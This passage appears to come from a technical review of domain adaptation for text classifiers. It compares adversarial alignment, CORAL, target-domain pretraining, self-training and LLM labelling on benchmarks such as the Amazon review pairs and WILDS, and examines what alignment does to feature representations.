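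Du and colleagues report a score of 90.12% for their method, BERT-DAAT, only 0.19 points above the plain fine-tuning baseline of Karouzos and colleagues. BERT-DAAT scores higher on six domain pairs and lower on six. Part of the gain that Du and colleagues measured may be due to their own baseline being weaker, since a better fine-tuned BERT leaves fewer errors for adaptation to fix.

The direction of the result is therefore more certain than its size. In the eight comparisons covered earlier, the effect of DANN ranged from −1.8 to +0.8 points, so a loss of two or three points is at the bad end of reported results. The experiment does show that an adversarial penalty can more than cancel the benefit of target-domain pretraining, even after a search over λ.

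### Several source domains

In *Transformer Based Multi-Source Domain Adaptation*, Wright and Augenstein (2020) tested whether two established techniques, adversarial training and mixtures of experts, still help when the encoder is a pretrained transformer. They did not propose an alignment method of their own. For sentiment, they trained on three Amazon domains and tested on the fourth. For rumour detection, they used 5,802 tweets about five news events, such as the Sydney siege and the Germanwings crash, and trained on four events and tested on the fifth. About a third of the tweets were rumours.

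The adversarial penalty acts on either the last layer of the encoder or an earlier one. DistilBERT has six layers, half as many as BERT-base. The "attention mixture" in the table combines one DistilBERT per source domain with a shared one, and learns how much weight to give each model's prediction.

| Encoder | Layer with the penalty | Amazon accuracy | Rumour F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| DistilBERT | none | 89.5% | 62.3 |
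| DistilBERT | 3 | 89.6% | 61.7 |
| DistilBERT | 6 | 89.3% | 61.4 |
| DistilBERT, attention mixture | none | 89.6% | 62.2 |
| DistilBERT, attention mixture | 3 | 89.2% | 61.8 |
| DistilBERT, attention mixture | 6 | 88.9% | 61.8 |
| BERT | none | 91.0% | 63.3 |
| BERT | 4 | 90.8% | 62.8 |
| BERT | 12 | 90.6% | 62.5 |

The DistilBERT figures are averages over five seeds and the BERT figures over three. Adversarial training lowered the score in eleven of the twelve comparisons, by 0.2 to 0.9 points, and raised it by 0.1 in the other. These differences are small. On the Amazon test set, 0.2 points is 16 of 8,000 reviews. The comparisons also share test data and baselines, so the eleven losses are weaker evidence than eleven independent ones would be. Penalizing the last layer never did better than penalizing an earlier layer, and usually did worse.

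The design favoured alignment because it was transductive and because, on Amazon, the classes were balanced in every domain, so there was no label shift.

In rumour detection, F1 changed more on some individual events than on average. On tweets about the Germanwings crash, a penalty on the last layer lowered F1 by 5.3 points for DistilBERT and 5.8 for BERT, while a penalty on an earlier layer raised it by 0.4 and 2.7. If events differ in their share of rumours, exact alignment must cause errors, for the reasons given in the theory section. With adversarial training, DistilBERT's validation score, apparently measured on tweets from the training events, rose from 82.4 to 83.3 or 83.4, while F1 on the unseen event fell. Someone choosing a model by its validation score would therefore have picked an adversarial one.

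The penalty in these experiments was weak, which limits what they can show. Wright and Augenstein searched 70 random combinations of learning rate, training length and similar settings, but took their adversarial weight of 0.003 from earlier work. Long and colleagues recommended 0.025 to 0.1 for BERT. The domain classifier also seems to have been a single linear layer, since it adds only 3,072 parameters, or 768 for each of the four Amazon domains. Training against it could therefore align little more than the feature means. A stronger penalty might have helped or hurt more. Wright and Augenstein did see the features change, and concluded that large pretrained models are already fairly robust to a change of domain.

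The gains came from making better use of the labelled source text. A simple average of the predictions from the shared model and the models for each source domain gave 89.9% on Amazon and an F1 of 64.1 on rumours, which were 0.4 and 1.8 points higher than a single DistilBERT. The combined models had four or five times as many parameters.

### Clinical notes

Negation detection in medical text means deciding whether a doctor's note reports a condition as present or absent. A system must not read "no sign of pneumonia" as a case of pneumonia, even though hospitals write notes in different styles. Before BERT, Miller, Bethard and colleagues (2017) tested several unsupervised adaptation algorithms on this task in *Unsupervised Domain Adaptation for Clinical Negation Detection*. Performance dropped dramatically on new kinds of clinical text, and adaptation recovered only a modest part of the loss.

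Three years later, members of the same group returned to the task with BERT. *Does BERT need domain adaptation for clinical negation detection?* (Lin, Bethard and colleagues, 2020) tested combinations of BERT and neural adaptation on four clinical datasets. Wright and Augenstein, who cite the result in support of their own, report that domain-adversarial training did not improve on BERT and that plain BERT performed best. This is useful evidence because the task has little in common with rating products and the researchers had set out to combine the two techniques.

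Miller, Laparra and Bethard (2021), in *Domain adaptation in practice*, built a pipeline to extract drug timelines from health records, with separate neural models for negation and for two kinds of time relation. Adaptation improved each model separately, but the researchers could not improve the whole pipeline because of the difficulty of choosing among trained models without target labels.

### Before BERT

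Doubts about adversarial training on the Amazon reviews are older than BERT. In *Strong Baselines for Neural Semi-supervised Learning under Domain Shift*, Ruder and Plank compared recent neural adaptation methods with techniques from the 1990s and 2000s that learn from a model's own predictions. Their network had one hidden layer of 50 units and took word counts as input. Average accuracy over the twelve pairs was:

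| Method | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Source labels only | 76.14% |
| DANN | 76.26% |
| Self-training | 77.35% |
| Tri-training | 79.05% |
| Multi-task tri-training | 79.15% |

In self-training, a model labels the target texts it is most confident about and then trains on them. Tri-training uses three models, each trained on a different random sample of the source data. When two agree on the label of a target text, the third trains on that text with that label. The three then vote on each test text. Ruder and Plank's multi-task version shares most parameters among the three models and trained five to six times faster.

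In Ruder and Plank's comparison, DANN gained 0.12 points and tri-training gained 2.91. They copied the DANN score from another paper, so a difference of 0.12 doesn't show whether DANN helped or hurt. However, they also added an adversarial loss to their own multi-task model and found that it didn't help. Because they validated on labelled target reviews, their own scores are probably a little higher than a user without target labels would get. They ran each sentiment experiment ten times and criticized earlier papers for reporting only averages on a high-variance dataset.

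### A large gain from Deep CORAL

*Private Text Generation by Seeding Large Language Model Prompts* (Nagesh, Chen and colleagues, 2025) uses Deep CORAL as one step in a method for sharing medical records. A hospital that is not allowed to release its patients' notes extracts key phrases from them with differential privacy, adding random noise that hides whether any one patient's note was in the collection. A large language model, here Anthropic's Claude 2, then writes synthetic notes around the phrases. Another hospital trains a classifier on the synthetic notes and applies it to its own real ones, so the source domain is synthetic text and the target domain is real text.

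Nagesh and colleagues tested two tasks. The first was to recognise heart failure patients from hospital discharge summaries, with equal numbers of positive and negative cases. The second was to sort short summaries of Wikipedia articles into 14 topics. The classifier was a small network on top of a pretrained encoder. Deep CORAL compared the synthetic texts with 3,000 real medical records or 7,000 real Wikipedia summaries, none of which were in the test set. A larger privacy budget means less noise.

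| Privacy budget | Medical, no CORAL | Medical, with CORAL | Wikipedia, no CORAL | Wikipedia, with CORAL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 58.7% | 71.6% | 72.8% | 77.9% |
| 10 | 58.4% | 71.7% | 77.1% | 80.4% |
| 11 | 55.0% | 72.2% | 77.0% | 82.4% |
| 15 | 60.3% | 72.2% | 81.2% | 85.1% |

Deep CORAL raised accuracy at every privacy level, by an average of 13.8 points on the medical task and 4.4 on the Wikipedia task. Training on real texts gave 76.0% accuracy on the medical task and 97.0% on Wikipedia. At the smallest privacy budget, CORAL closed three quarters of the gap between plain fine-tuning and training on real texts on the medical task, and about a fifth on Wikipedia. Ryu and Lee had measured gains of 0.2 to 0.8 points from the same penalty on product reviews.

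A further experiment suggests why the medical gain was so large. Claude wrote its notes in a format of its own, unlike that of the hospital's records. Nagesh and colleagues tried showing it six real notes, three from each class, so that it could imitate them:

| Adaptation | Medical, budget 6 | Wikipedia, budget 11 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 58.7% | 77.0% |
| Examples in the prompt | 71.0% | 79.6% |
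| Deep CORAL | 71.6% | 82.4% |
| Both | 72.4% | 83.3% |

On the medical task, the examples did almost as well as CORAL. Once the notes were in the right format, CORAL's gain fell from 12.9 points to 1.4, so it had apparently been correcting mostly for a difference in format unrelated to heart failure. Alignment should be good at this, because removing such a difference loses no information about the classes. Adapting from book reviews to kitchen reviews is harder, because the words that differ between the domains also express the sentiment.

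Changing the input can also remove a difference in format. In another experiment, Nagesh and colleagues skipped the language model, trained the classifier directly on the lists of private key phrases, and reduced each test record to a similar list. This scored 75.1% on the medical task at the smallest budget, compared with 71.6% for synthetic notes with CORAL. On the Wikipedia task it scored 71.7%, compared with 77.9% with CORAL, so whether it beats CORAL depends on the data.

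The examples in the prompt require a few real labelled texts, while CORAL needs only unlabelled ones, which is an advantage when no one at the receiving hospital has time to label records. Nagesh and colleagues used CORAL off the shelf and had little stake in it, but they did not compare it with target-domain pretraining or any other adaptation method. Their results show that alignment beats no adaptation for this shift, but not whether another method would have done as well.

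### What researchers compare against now

By 2026, large language models could label target texts, which changed the methods that domain adaptation had to be compared with. Shubeli, Vilenchik and Golan (2026), in *Self-Train, Then Buy*, studied how to adapt a BERT hate speech classifier from one dataset to another. They used three datasets of social media posts, which give six source-target pairs, and three seeds. They also reran four earlier methods that adapt without target labels, using BERT-base and the same data splits: target-domain pretraining, UDALM, tri-training, and pooling the labelled posts of both non-target datasets. None of the four aligns features, so the comparison includes no score for DANN, CORAL or MMD.

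| Method | Mean AUROC on the target |
|---|---|
| BERT self-training | 0.647 |
| Plain fine-tuning on one source | 0.672 |
| Tri-training | 0.703 |
| Target-domain pretraining | 0.711 |
| UDALM | 0.715 |
| Pooling two labelled sources | 0.731 |
| BERT trained on LLaMA-3's labels | 0.861 |
| LLaMA-3 classifying the posts directly | 0.874 |

Shubeli and colleagues asked the instruction-tuned, 8-billion-parameter version of Meta's LLaMA-3 about each post in ten wordings and averaged the answers. They then trained BERT on the target posts for which LLaMA-3 gave one answer a probability of at least 85%. This raised BERT's AUROC by 0.189, compared with 0.039 for target-domain pretraining and 0.043 for UDALM.

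The older methods ranked in the same order as before, but by smaller margins. UDALM had been clearly better than target-domain pretraining on the Amazon reviews, but here it was only 0.004 ahead, well within the variation between seeds. Each of these two methods got about half of its gain from a single pair. Tri-training's gain came partly from combining models, since averaging three source-trained classifiers, before any use of target text, already gave 0.688. Pooling did best of the four, and most of its gain remained when Shubeli and colleagues cut the pooled data to the size of the largest single source. This suggests that variety in the labelled text mattered more than quantity.

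Hate speech is a hard case for every method that relies on unlabelled text, because the datasets define hate differently. One covers only hatred of women and immigrants. In another, Shubeli and colleagues counted a tweet as hate if most annotators had called it merely offensive and at least one had called it hate speech. Such tweets make up about 70% of that dataset's hate class. The same post could therefore have different correct labels in two datasets. Neither feature alignment nor target-domain pretraining can correct this concept shift. LLaMA-3 can use information from outside the source dataset, but its confident labels still disagreed with the annotators' labels for 7%, 24% and 35% of posts in the three adaptation sets.

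Human labels from the target provide the same kind of information. With human labels on 200 randomly chosen target posts, BERT reached 0.765 without LLaMA-3, better than all four older methods. With 2,000 it reached 0.891, and adding LLaMA-3's labels raised this to 0.899. When collecting 200 labels is feasible, it may be a better use of time than tuning an unsupervised method.

Language models may have seen these public datasets during pretraining, which would inflate their scores. Shubeli and colleagues checked this by testing OLMo-7B, whose pretraining data are public, on a fourth dataset after removing every text that matched those data. OLMo-7B scored 0.870 and BERT trained on its labels scored 0.839, compared with 0.632 for plain fine-tuning, so the advantage does not depend on memorised test texts. But a weak labeller can do serious harm. OLMo-1B, with about a billion parameters, scored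 0.357 on the same data, which is worse than guessing, and training on its labels lowered BERT's score to 0.371. Shubeli and colleagues note that a small labelled sample from the target would have revealed the problem beforehand.

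## What alignment does to the features

When an alignment method does no better than plain fine-tuning, it may have failed to make the domains alike, or it may have made them alike without helping the classifier. A stronger penalty might fix the first problem but not the second. Researchers can't tell the two cases apart from accuracy scores alone, so they have to examine the feature vectors.

### Measured distances between domains

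Karouzos and colleagues did this for the four versions of BERT in their accuracy comparison. For each of the twelve Amazon pairs, they took the CLS vectors of 2,000 source and 2,000 target reviews and trained a support vector machine to tell the domains apart. Its error gave the proxy A-distance. Averaged over the pairs, the results relative to plain fine-tuning were:

| Method | Proxy A-distance | Target accuracy |
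|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training after target-domain pretraining | lower | 2.25 points lower |
| Target-domain pretraining | lower by about as much | 0.85 points higher |
| UDALM | about the same | 1.81 points higher |

Adversarial training therefore brought the domains closer together, but it started from the target-pretrained model, which was already about as well aligned without any alignment loss. The adversarial step seems to have added little alignment, and it lowered accuracy.

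UDALM started from the same pretrained model and left the domains about as far apart as plain fine-tuning did, yet it was the most accurate of the four. The domains may stay apart because UDALM keeps training the encoder to predict masked words during fine-tuning, but only in target reviews. This would encourage the encoder to keep information about target text that it does not need for source text, and a domain classifier can use that information.

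Karouzos and colleagues found no correlation between distance and target accuracy across the methods. Four averages are too few to rule out a weak relationship, but they show that a small distance is neither necessary nor sufficient for good accuracy. Source error was a better predictor, since models with lower source error also had lower target error.

### Three explanations for the adversarial losses

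Karouzos and colleagues offer three explanations for the poor results of adversarial training: label swapping, a distorted feature space and a higher source error.

In some runs, the domain classifier's answers became reversed, and this label swapping can look like successful alignment. If the classifier gives the wrong domain a probability of 90% for every review, its loss is 2.30, far above the 0.693 of a classifier that guesses. The encoder still hasn't hidden the domains, because reversing every answer would make the classifier right every time, and a newly trained classifier would find a distance of 2. Karouzos and colleagues could prevent swapping only by extensive tuning. Swapping probably doesn't explain most of the loss in their final results, because the measured distance was low.

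Their evidence for distortion comes from t-SNE plots, which place high-dimensional vectors on a page so that close neighbours stay close. They plotted the features of kitchen and DVD reviews under all four training methods. Adversarial training grouped source and target reviews tightly together, especially the positive ones, but distorted the overall arrangement. Repeated plots for all twelve pairs showed the same pattern. But t-SNE does not preserve cluster sizes or the distances between clusters, so these plots cannot show how severe the distortion was or how many errors it caused.

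The third explanation is that learning features that defeat the domain classifier raises the encoder's task loss on source reviews. This fits Karouzos and colleagues' experiments, where source and target errors moved together. Evidence elsewhere is mixed. In Wright and Augenstein's experiments, adversarial training lowered DistilBERT's validation accuracy on Amazon reviews from 91.7% to between 91.2% and 91.5%, but it raised the validation score for rumour detection.

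Harkare and colleagues compared DANN with three other methods from earlier work, using tweets as the target. DANN's source F1 was 0.952, about the same as the others' (0.945 to 0.954), but its F1 on tweets was 0.688, compared with 0.703 to 0.707 for the others. A higher source error therefore cannot explain DANN's lower F1 on tweets, although that gap is smaller than the variation between seeds.

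Harkare and colleagues blame a collapse of the features, but this explanation doesn't fit their experiment. They argue that the domain classifier recognises tweets by surface cues such as length, and that gradient reversal then removes these cues without improving the sentiment features. But tweets were the held-out domain, so the domain classifier never saw one during training. They also didn't measure the features, and a complete collapse would have ruined the source score too.

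### Feature plots by layer

Wright and Augenstein used principal component analysis (PCA) to plot features from DistilBERT's last layer along the two directions in which the features vary most. They plotted 500 random texts from each data split. The unseen domain was kitchen reviews for sentiment and tweets about the Sydney siege for rumours.

For a single DistilBERT on reviews, the adversarial penalty slightly changed the plot of layer 6 features. Accuracy on kitchen reviews was 90.1% without the penalty, 90.0% with it on layer 6, and 90.3% with it on layer 3. The plot changed more clearly for the mixture of several DistilBERT models. Without the penalty, kitchen reviews clustered in one region. With the penalty on layer 3, the plot resembled that of the single DistilBERT, but accuracy stayed at 90.4%. A penalty on layer 6 changed the plot little.

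In rumour detection, the penalty made the single model's features less spread out, and F1 on the Sydney tweets fell from 63.3 to 63.2 or 62.1, depending on the layer. The smaller spread may mean that the features lost information, or only that the encoder scaled them down.

A plot of this kind can also hide a large difference between domains, so overlap in the plot is weak evidence of alignment. Suppose that sentiment and length each have a variance of 1 and the same distribution in both domains. Along another direction, source texts average −0.25 and target texts +0.25, each with a standard deviation of 0.1. The total variance along this direction is 0.07, so PCA leaves it out and the domains overlap completely in the plot. A domain classifier that uses this direction would misclassify 0.6% of texts, which gives a proxy A-distance of 1.98.

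A 2026 t-SNE plot by Tran and colleagues shows the domains mixed and the sentiment classes separated after training with alignment losses on frozen embeddings from the Qwen3 language model. They did not measure the distance between domains or publish a matching plot without alignment, so it is unclear how much of the mixing the alignment losses caused.

Wright and Augenstein also found a reason why alignment may have little to correct in pretrained models. They trained a separate DistilBERT on each Amazon domain and compared the models' predictions on unseen reviews. The models agreed with each other much more than convolutional networks trained the same way did. If a model trained on books and one trained on electronics give mostly the same answers, they rely less on patterns peculiar to their own domains.

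### Information that survives the adversary

The accuracy of DANN's own domain classifier is a poor measure of alignment, because the encoder is trained to defeat that classifier. In *Adversarial Removal of Demographic Attributes from Text Data*, Elazar and Goldberg (2018) used gradient reversal to hide the race, gender or age of a tweet's author, then trained a new classifier to predict the hidden attribute from the encoder's features. Race was inferred mainly from dialect. The main task was to predict either the sentiment of a tweet or whether it mentioned another user. The encoder was a one-layer recurrent network without pretraining.

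After training, they froze the encoder and trained a new classifier of the same design on the same tweets. The classes were balanced, so guessing gives 50%. The last column converts the new classifier's accuracy to a proxy A-distance, as if the two groups of authors were domains:

| Main task and hidden attribute | Adversary's accuracy | New classifier, no adversarial training | New classifier, after adversarial training | Equivalent A-distance |
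|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment, race | 51.0% | 64.5% | 56.0% | 0.24 |
| Mentions, race | 53.9% | 71.5% | 63.1% | 0.52 |
| Mentions, gender | 50.5% | 60.1% | 58.5% | 0.34 |
| Mentions, age | 50.4% | 59.4% | 57.3% | 0.29 |

Adversarial training removed only part of the information in every case, although the adversary's accuracy suggested that it had removed nearly all. It also lowered accuracy on the main task by 1.9 to 2.7 points in three of the four cases.

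Stronger adversaries helped only somewhat. Elazar and Goldberg tried hidden layers of up to 8,000 units, values of λ up to 5 and several adversaries at once, but no setting worked best in every case or removed the attribute completely. Five adversaries reduced the recovery of race in the sentiment task from 56.0% to 54.8%. Training became unstable as the adversaries got stronger. At λ = 5 the sentiment classifier did no better than chance, and with ten adversaries the main task could not be trained.

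In one setting, the new classifier was 42.8% accurate. Elazar and Goldberg count this as a leak of 7.2 points above chance, since reversing its answers would give 57.2%. Likewise, a domain accuracy near zero in DANN is as bad a sign as one near 100%, because the features still separate the domains, with the labels swapped.

Rare words may be one source of the remaining information. The tweets for which the new classifiers consistently guessed the author's race contained rarer words than the tweets on which they performed at chance. A rare word receives few updates during training, so the adversary has few chances to remove its connection to race. Domain-adversarial training could leave domain information in product names and technical terms for the same reason.

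The leaks for gender and age may matter less than they first seemed to. *Adversarial Removal of Demographic Attributes Revisited* (Barrett, Kementchedjhieva et al., 2019), which Elazar co-wrote, repeated those experiments and then tested the new classifiers on text from other sources. After adversarial training, the classifiers predicted gender with 53.7% accuracy and age with 53.5% on other tweets from the original collection. On hotel reviews, blogs and other social media, accuracy was between 48.3% and 52.6%, except for age on blogs, where it was 55.1%.

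Without adversarial training, the age classifier reached 67.9% on the original collection of tweets but only about 51% on hotel reviews, apparently because it had learned correlations specific to that collection. Barrett and colleagues did not retest race, where Elazar and Goldberg had found the largest leak.

To show that two domains differ in feature space, a new classifier should separate texts from new authors or products, not just texts held out from the same sample. Otherwise, a proxy A-distance calculated on one small collection may be too high.

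Recent experiments outside text have also found that features can defeat an adversary and still carry the information it was trained to detect. *SuperCM* (2025), on image classification, reports proxy A-distances of 1.88 to 1.98 after DANN training for three pairs of domains, so a new classifier could tell the domains apart with an error of 3% or less. Adding the paper's clustering loss lowered the distances only slightly, to between 1.82 and 1.92. In *Age Predictors Through the Lens of Generalization, Bias Mitigation, and Interpretability* (2026), gradient reversal weakened the adversary's predictions during training, but logistic regression afterwards still recovered much of the attribute the training was meant to hide. A stronger penalty usually reduced how much it recovered. The paper attributes the remaining signal to the adversary's limited capacity and to attributes that are correlated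 with the prediction target.

### Domain clusters in pretrained models

Domain information is prominent in language models even before fine-tuning. In *Unsupervised Domain Clusters in Pretrained Language Models*, Aharoni and Goldberg (2020) took 2,000 sentences from each of five sources: film subtitles, medical documents, European Union law, the Koran and software manuals. They averaged each model's final-layer vectors over the words of each sentence and clustered the averages without using the sentences' sources. They labelled each cluster with its most common source and measured the share of sentences whose source matched their cluster's label.

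With five clusters, BERT-base matched 87.7% of sentences. The best result was 89.9%, from RoBERTa-large with fifteen clusters. GPT-2, which predicts each word from the preceding ones only, matched 70.3% with five clusters, and averages of older word vectors matched 53.7%. The misplaced sentences averaged 11.6 word pieces, compared with 20.5 overall, and many of the mistakes were reasonable. For example, the algorithm put a sentence from the legal collection about viruses into the medical cluster.

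*A Margin Perspective on LoRA* (2026) compared how domain and class affect the features of unmodified pretrained models on three image and three text benchmarks, including Amazon reviews. Features of the same class had an average correlation of 0.191 within a domain but 0.018 across domains. Features of different classes within one domain had a correlation of 0.072, so before fine-tuning, sharing a domain made two examples more alike than sharing a class. Training on source labels has to change this pattern, with or without an alignment penalty.

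Larger models also encode domain information. Hipolito Garcia, Madrigal Diaz and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring How LLMs Capture and Represent Domain-Specific Knowledge*, found that the hidden states of large language models distinguished queries even from related domains before the models produced any output. They used these states to choose which model should answer. Zhao, Ziser and Cohen (2022), in *Understanding Domain Learning in Language Models Through Subpopulation Analysis*, compared a model trained on several domains with models trained on one domain each. The larger versions of the multi-domain model stored domain-specific information as if they were several single-domain models joined together. A large model may therefore have room for both task and domain information, so that removing the domain information would bring little benefit.

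Domains differ much less in the Amazon benchmark than in Aharoni and Goldberg's collection. In *Domain Divergences*, Kashyap, Hazarika and colleagues (2020) used silhouette scores to test whether datasets form separate groups. The score is positive when texts lie closer to their own dataset than to the nearest other one, near zero when datasets overlap, and negative when many texts lie closer to another dataset. For four Amazon product categories and a set of film reviews, the scores under eight distance measures ranged from −0.20 to +0.02. The datasets overlapped heavily, although a trained classifier may still find a direction that separates them.

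### Distance as a predictor of accuracy loss

Distance between domains might still be useful for predicting which transfers will go badly. Kashyap and colleagues tested twelve measures on 130 source-target pairs by training DistilBERT on each source and recording how much its score fell on the target. The tasks were part-of-speech tagging, named entity recognition (finding the names of people, places and organisations) and sentiment. The table shows the correlation of five measures with the drop:

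| Measure | Part-of-speech tagging | Named entities | Sentiment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proxy A-distance | 0.48 | 0.43 | 0.54 |
| CORAL | 0.35 | 0.48 | 0.27 |
| MMD, Gaussian kernel | 0.40 | 0.22 | 0.54 |
| Jensen–Shannon divergence of word frequencies | 0.41 | 0.48 | 0.71 |
| Cosine distance | 0.02 | 0.22 | −0.01 |

The proxy A-distance predicted the drop fairly reliably on all three tasks, but an ordinary correlation of 0.54 accounts for only about 29% of the variation. On sentiment, comparing word frequencies worked better than any measure based on DistilBERT's features. The CORAL figure for sentiment could be due to chance, since five domains give only 20 pairs.

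These correlations are compatible with what Karouzos and colleagues found, because they compared training methods on the same datasets, while Kashyap and colleagues compared pairs of datasets and found that a model loses more accuracy when the texts differ more. An alignment penalty can reduce the distance between feature vectors, but it cannot change how often words occur in the reviews or teach the model what an unfamiliar word means. Target-domain pretraining can teach the model about such words, and it reduced the distance as a side effect.

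How well divergence predicts the performance drop also depends on how the drop is defined. *Measuring the Robustness of NLP Models to Domain Shifts* (2023) distinguishes the fall from the source score from the shortfall against a model trained on target labels. Jensen–Shannon divergence predicted the shortfall better, while the fall from the source score depended more on whether the target domain was simply harder. The correlations were also stronger where performance dropped more.

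Other attempts to predict transfer from a model's internals have had less success. Harkare and colleagues measured how much each word contributed to RoBERTa's predictions and compared the average pattern on source and target texts. Over twelve transfer pairs, three versions of this measure had correlations of 0.21, 0.007 and 0.04 with the fall in F1. With so few pairs, a correlation below about 0.58 could easily be chance. When they compared only words found in both domains, these were mostly general ones such as "great" and "terrible", whose contribution hardly changes between domains.

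*Can Embedding Similarity Predict Cross-Lingual Transfer?* (2026) examined a similar question for transfer between African languages, using three multilingual models and five similarity measures. Similarity predicted transfer well for part-of-speech tagging and named entity recognition. For sentiment, only 2 of the 15 combinations of model and measure gave a statistically significant correlation. However, the sentiment test had only 30 language pairs, and the similarity scores came from a different kind of text than the tweets to be classified, so the test could have missed a moderate relationship.

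## Shared benchmarks and the choice of settings without target labels

Scores for plain fine-tuned BERT on the twelve Amazon pairs differ by up to four points between papers, which makes the reported gains hard to compare. A shared benchmark partly solves this by fixing the data splits, the model and the scoring rule. It also needs a rule about which labels researchers may use to choose settings such as the alignment weight λ. In image experiments, that rule has mattered more than the choice of method.

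### WILDS and its 2021 extension

*WILDS* (Koh, Sagawa and colleagues, 2020) assembles ten datasets in which training and test data differ for a natural reason, such as a new hospital, country or group of users. The benchmark provides standard training, validation and test sets, default models and scoring code. The team trained every model with at least three random seeds and, on most datasets, chose settings and stopping times using labelled data from separate validation domains. For example, if the test images come from one hospital, the validation images come from another, so tuning uses no data from the test hospital.

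The 2020 experiments used no unlabelled data. In 2021, *Extending the WILDS Benchmark for Unsupervised Adaptation* added 14.5 million unlabelled examples to eight of the ten datasets, so the benchmark could now test unsupervised domain adaptation. The labelled data stayed the same. For each method and dataset, the team sampled ten random settings, kept the one with the best validation score and reran it with several seeds. Methods that used unlabelled data got about twice as much compute as plain training.

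In the sentiment dataset, Amazon-WILDS, a model predicts a review's star rating from one to five. The domains are reviewers, not product categories. The training set has 245,502 reviews by 1,252 people, and the validation and test sets each have 100,050 reviews by 1,334 other people. The unlabelled target text is another 268,761 reviews by the test reviewers, so a method can adapt to these people without seeing the test reviews.

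The score is the 10th percentile of per-reviewer accuracy, the value that about nine in ten of the 1,334 test reviewers exceed. Koh and colleagues chose this measure because an average hides large differences between people. Their plain DistilBERT classified 71.9% of the test reviews correctly, but its accuracy for individual reviewers ranged from 12% to 100% and was 53.8% at the 10th percentile. If all reviewers' reviews were equally hard to classify, chance alone would put the 10th percentile at 65.4%.

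The 2021 results, also with DistilBERT, were as follows, with standard deviations between seeds in brackets:

| Method | Accuracy at the 10th percentile | Average accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Plain fine-tuning | 54.2% (0.8) | 72.0% (0.1) |
| Target-domain pretraining | 53.9% (0.7) | 71.9% (0.4) |
| DANN | 53.3% (0.0) | 71.7% (0.1) |
| CORAL | 53.3% (0.0) | 71.7% (0.1) |
| Self-training | 52.3% (1.1) | 71.6% (0.1) |
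| Plain fine-tuning with labels for the target text too | 56.4% (0.8) | 73.6% (0.1) |

None of the four methods that used unlabelled text beat plain fine-tuning on either measure.

CORAL and DANN have identical 10th-percentile scores, and neither varied between seeds. This need not be a copying error, because each test reviewer has exactly 75 reviews, so a reviewer's accuracy is always a multiple of 1/75, or 1.33 points. A score of 53.3% means 40 of 75 reviews were classified correctly, and the nearest possible scores are 52.0% and 54.7%. Two models get the same score unless their 10th-percentile reviewers differ by at least one correct prediction. The 2020 results include other scores that did not vary between seeds, such as 52.0%, 54.7% and 57.3%, which are 39, 41 and 43 out of 75.

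By the same arithmetic, the gap to plain fine-tuning is small. Three runs with 41, 41 and 40 correct reviews would give a mean of 54.2% and a standard deviation of 0.8. If those were the fine-tuning counts, CORAL and DANN each classified one fewer review correctly in two of the three runs.

Average accuracy is a finer measure because it uses all 100,050 test reviews. CORAL and DANN each lost 0.3 points on it, about three times the standard deviation between seeds, so alignment probably did a little harm. Their averages also agree to one decimal place, which cannot be due to the 75 reviews. This tie is unsurprising, though, because the averages of all five methods without target labels are within 0.4 points of each other.

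There was little for any method to gain, because even labels for all the unlabelled target reviews added only 2.2 points at the 10th percentile and 1.6 on average. Adding labels for 2.9 million reviews by 21,694 people outside the test set raised the 10th percentile to 54.7% and the average to 73.1%. Labels from the target reviewers therefore helped more, although there were only about a tenth as many.

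The tuning may have put DANN at a disadvantage. The team sampled λ between 0.1 and 10, but Long and colleagues recommend values of at most 0.1 for BERT.

Target-domain pretraining also did not help, although it had given small gains on the twelve Amazon pairs. The WILDS team suggest that BERT's original training text is already fairly close to product reviews, and much further from the biomedical and computer science papers where continued pretraining had helped. They also ran the pretraining for a fixed 1,000 steps without tuning it. The supply of labels may be another reason, since Amazon-WILDS has about as many labelled reviews as unlabelled target ones, while the twelve-pair benchmark has up to ten unlabelled target reviews for each labelled one.

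### CORAL without target text

In their 2020 experiments, Koh and colleagues used CORAL for domain generalisation, penalising differences in feature means and covariances between training domains. On Amazon-WILDS, where each training reviewer is a domain, CORAL reached 52.9% accuracy at the 10th percentile of reviewers, compared with 53.8% for plain fine-tuning. Its average accuracy was 71.1%, compared with 71.9%. Each batch held only eight reviews, so the covariance matrix of DistilBERT's 768 features for each reviewer was estimated from fewer than eight texts and was mostly noise.

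On the other text classification dataset, CivilComments-WILDS, CORAL seemed to do much better. The task is to decide whether a comment on an online article is toxic. Classifiers tend to flag harmless comments that mention certain demographic identities, so the benchmark divides the test comments into 16 groups, one for each combination of eight identities and two labels, and reports the lowest accuracy in any group. Plain fine-tuning scored 56.0% and CORAL scored 65.6%.

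The gain came from resampling, not alignment. Koh and colleagues gave CORAL four domains, one for each combination of the toxicity label and whether the comment mentions Black identity. Their code also drew equal numbers of comments from the four domains, which plain fine-tuning did not do. With that sampling and no penalty, the score was 66.2%. Balancing only toxic and non-toxic comments gave 69.2%.

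Domains that depend on the label are also a poor choice for alignment, because making the features of toxic and non-toxic comments similar removes information that the classifier needs. The search over λ picked the lowest value available for this dataset, as it did for most of the others in the benchmark.

The 2021 experiments did not test CORAL or DANN on CivilComments because its labelled and unlabelled comments come from the same distribution. With class-balanced batches, plain fine-tuning scored 66.6%, target-domain pretraining 65.7% and self-training 66.9%. The standard deviations were between 1.6 and 2.6 points, so the differences are too small to rank the methods.

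### A check on the code

In 2021, both alignment methods scored below plain training on all six datasets where the team ran them, although some of the differences were well within noise. A faulty implementation could produce the same pattern, so the team tested the code on DomainNet, a standard image collection for domain adaptation, by training a network on photographs of objects and adapting it to sketches.

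| Method | Accuracy on photographs | Accuracy on sketches |
|---|---|---|
| Plain training | 82.5% | 35.9% |
| CORAL | 79.1% | 33.6% |
| DANN | 77.8% | 39.4% |
| FixMatch, a form of self-training | 80.8% | 50.2% |

All the adaptation methods except CORAL beat plain training on sketches. DANN's score was close to the 40.0% that another group had reported for it, so its poor results elsewhere are probably not due to a bug. This check doesn't provide similar evidence for CORAL.

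DomainNet was an easier test for adaptation than WILDS in two ways. With plain training, performance fell 47 points from photographs to sketches, which left adaptation a lot to recover. The team also used labelled sketches to choose the settings, as is common on this dataset, whereas on WILDS they tuned on a separate validation domain.

### Reviewers as domains

Alignment methods were designed for domains that differ as a whole, such as photographs and sketches. WILDS assigned Amazon reviewers to the training and test sets at random, so the two pools of reviews have the same distribution apart from sampling variation. CORAL and DANN compared these pools, which had no systematic difference to remove.

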